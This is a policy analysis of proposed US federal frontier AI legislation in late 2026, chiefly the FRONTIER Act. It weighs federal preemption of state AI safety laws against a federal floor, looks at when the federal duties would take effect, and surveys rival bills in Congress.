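Obernolte argues that Congress can protect the public from catastrophic risk and still give developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, contrasted the bill's uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has also argued for uniformity.

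For frontier developers the benefit would be modest unless many more states passed laws of their own.

Uniform rules could also help with safety. If a model's weights were stolen, the company could send one report to the Commerce Department instead of separate ones to several states. State attorneys general could choose to receive copies and could sue developers under the federal law. States would lose the power to write their own rules on these subjects, but they would still receive much of the information and do some of the enforcement.

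A state attorney general could not sue a company while the federal government was suing it for the same violation, and a state case already under way would have to pause. A slow federal lawsuit could therefore delay enforcement by a state more determined to pursue the case.

### When the federal duties start late, or never

The July bill's preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would take effect as soon as the bill became law. Many of the federal duties would begin later.

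| Federal duty | When it would begin |
|---|---|
| Transparency report with a new model | Immediately |
| Incident reports to the Commerce Department | Once the Under Secretary sets up a reporting channel, due within 180 days |
| Safety framework and compliance audit | After one year |
| Outside assessment of whether safeguards are adequate | One year after the Under Secretary licenses the first assessor able to take on the work |

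For up to six months, then, a developer might have no agency to report an incident to, except the police in an emergency. For up to a year, no American law would require it to have a safety framework. Companies would probably keep their published frameworks, but a company that weakened its framework during that year would face no penalty under a frontier law.

The greater risk is that the Under Secretary does nothing. If the Under Secretary never licensed an assessor, the duty to have safeguards assessed would never take effect. State attorneys general can opt in to enforcement only under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write. Without those regulations, they probably could not sue, and enforcement would depend on the US attorney general. This is a realistic concern because the skeptical Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, would appoint the Under Secretary. The yearly compliance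 audit, however, would begin after a year even if the Under Secretary did nothing.

The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing AI, proposed in its response to the July bill that the state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. The Illinois audit, for example, would end only when federal audits had begun. Congress could go further and let the state duties return if the Commerce Department missed its deadlines.

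The June draft's frontier duties and its preemption of state laws would both have lasted only three years. Large developers would have had a year to publish their frameworks, so that duty would have applied for as little as two years.

State laws would probably have become enforceable again afterwards, since preemption normally suspends a state law without repealing it. But the state offices might have lost their staff by then, especially New York's, which depends on developers' fees. Congress could also have renewed the preemption but not the duties, which would have produced the kind of moratorium that the Senate rejected in 2025.

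The July bill has no end date, so its federal duties would not suddenly expire. But its limits on states would also remain unless Congress changed them, even if models developed in ways Congress had not anticipated when it wrote the federal rules.

### The case for a floor

A federal floor avoids most of these problems. State duties would still apply if the Commerce Department were late, and a state could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress. In November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act so that it no longer preempts stronger state laws.

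The main objection to a federal floor is that it would add federal rules to the three existing state laws without replacing any of them. Developers would have more paperwork, and states could still pass more laws that differ from one another.

The states' equivalence clauses could solve part of this. The compliance audit in the July bill follows the Illinois text closely, so Illinois might well accept the federal rules in place of its whole frontier law. New York could recognize the July bill's incident rule, which has the same 72-hour deadline as its own. A developer could then follow mostly federal rules, and each state could withdraw its recognition if federal enforcement failed. For safety this seems better than preemption, because the states would give up their rules only while the federal ones worked. Developers would have less certainty, since a state could also withdraw its recognition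 for worse reasons.

### Congress in December 2026

In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a draft in September, and Maria Cantwell put forward her own framework in October. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) included neither proposal in its 4 December count of three serious frontier bills.

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage |
|---|---|---|
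| Revised FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan | Revised in November |
| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced |

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act, Democrats Jacobs and Beyer and Republican Maloy, published an outline of the bill on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

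According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would preempt stronger state laws, which they call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

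A White House body called the SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, a year before the Illinois audit duty begins. The demand isn't based on a statute, so a later administration could drop it without asking Congress.

None of these bills is likely to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The House sent the July version of the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

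Democrats will then control the House, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach a vote. This should help Trahan, who sits on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received her bill. Democratic control also makes a ceiling much harder to pass. But a floor would still normally need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of President Trump, whose advisers asked Congress in March to replace state laws on AI development.

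If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws stay in force. Supporters of a floor can therefore wait longer than supporters of preemption, at least for the existing duties. But while they wait, no federal agency gains the staff, licensed assessors or emergency powers that both the July bill and its successors would provide.
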